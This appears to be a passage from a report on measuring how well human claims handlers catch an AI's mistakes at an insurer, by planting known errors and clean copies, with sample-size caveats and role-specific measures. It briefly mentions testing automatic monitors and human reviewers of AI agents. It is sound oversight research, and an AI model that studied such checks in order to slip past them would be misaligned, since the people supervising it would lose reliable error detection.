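Measuring a catch rate on ordinary work is slow when the AI makes few errors, and the errors that everyone missed go uncounted. Planting errors is quicker. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons or bombs to X-ray images of real luggage. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this method measures screeners' performance, gives them feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and lets them see threats more often.

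Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose the same for people who review the work of AI agents inside AI companies. They note that US clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose results are known but not disclosed to the laboratory. AI companies have begun to test their automatic monitors this way, but none has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them; Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used hired testers.

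An insurer could plant errors as follows:

1. It collects real mistakes that the AI made on past claims, since invented ones may be too easy. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), AI reviewers found the first 100 planted errors so easily that the test was useless. Harder errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. The insurer could likewise plant a refusal that leaves out a clause restoring the cover.
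2. It grades the errors by difficulty and prepares correct versions of the same claims. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did this with scientific papers, using one clean copy and three copies with subtle, clear and blatant errors. The clean copies measure false alarms, which planted errors alone can't do.
3. It mixes these claims into normal work and gives each version to a different handler. Handlers know that tests occur but not when.
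4. The system intercepts every test decision before it reaches a customer, and handlers later learn what they missed.

The number of planted errors affects the result, because handlers may miss errors more often when errors are rare, as people do when they search images for rare targets. If the insurer's AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 claims and the insurer plants another 40, errors become five times as common, and handlers may catch a larger share than they normally would. Planting a few errors each week for a year gives a more realistic figure.

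Small tests are also imprecise. If handlers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. If they catch 120 of 200, the range is 53% to 67%. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate everyday performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

The insurer can supplement planted errors with real ones that come to light later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording, for each defect in an AI's output, how severe it was, how long it took to discover, and whether and how a person had reviewed the output. Reviewed claims may turn out to contain more errors than unreviewed ones only because the insurer sent handlers the hardest claims.

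### Measures for each role

The three-way comparison shows whether the handler helps, but not where she makes mistakes. To find those, the insurer needs a measure that fits her role.

| Role | Measure | What the insurer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | Coverage, and how often she picks the right option when the list contains it and at least one other | The full list and the right decision |
| Modifying | Error after the edit minus error before it | The AI's figure, her figure and the true amount |
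| Verifying | Catch rate and false rejection rate | Planted errors and correct proposals |
| Supplying context | Proposals that her notes correct minus proposals they spoil | The AI's proposals with and without the notes |

When people edit the AI's estimates, the insurer should average the change in error as well as count the edits that helped. If three edits change the error by −€200, −€100 and +€450, two of them helped, but the average error rose by €50. The true amount must also be independent of the AI's estimate. A plumber who learns that the insurer has approved €2,400 may bill exactly that amount, which would make the estimate look perfect. The vending machine experiment avoided this kind of problem by measuring actual sales.

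If a person has more than one role in a decision, each role has to be measured separately. Suppose a claims handler adds a note about a phone call, the AI changes its proposal from refusal to payment, and she approves it. Comparing the revised proposal with her final decision would suggest that she contributed nothing. The insurer can see her contribution only if it also runs the AI without the note.
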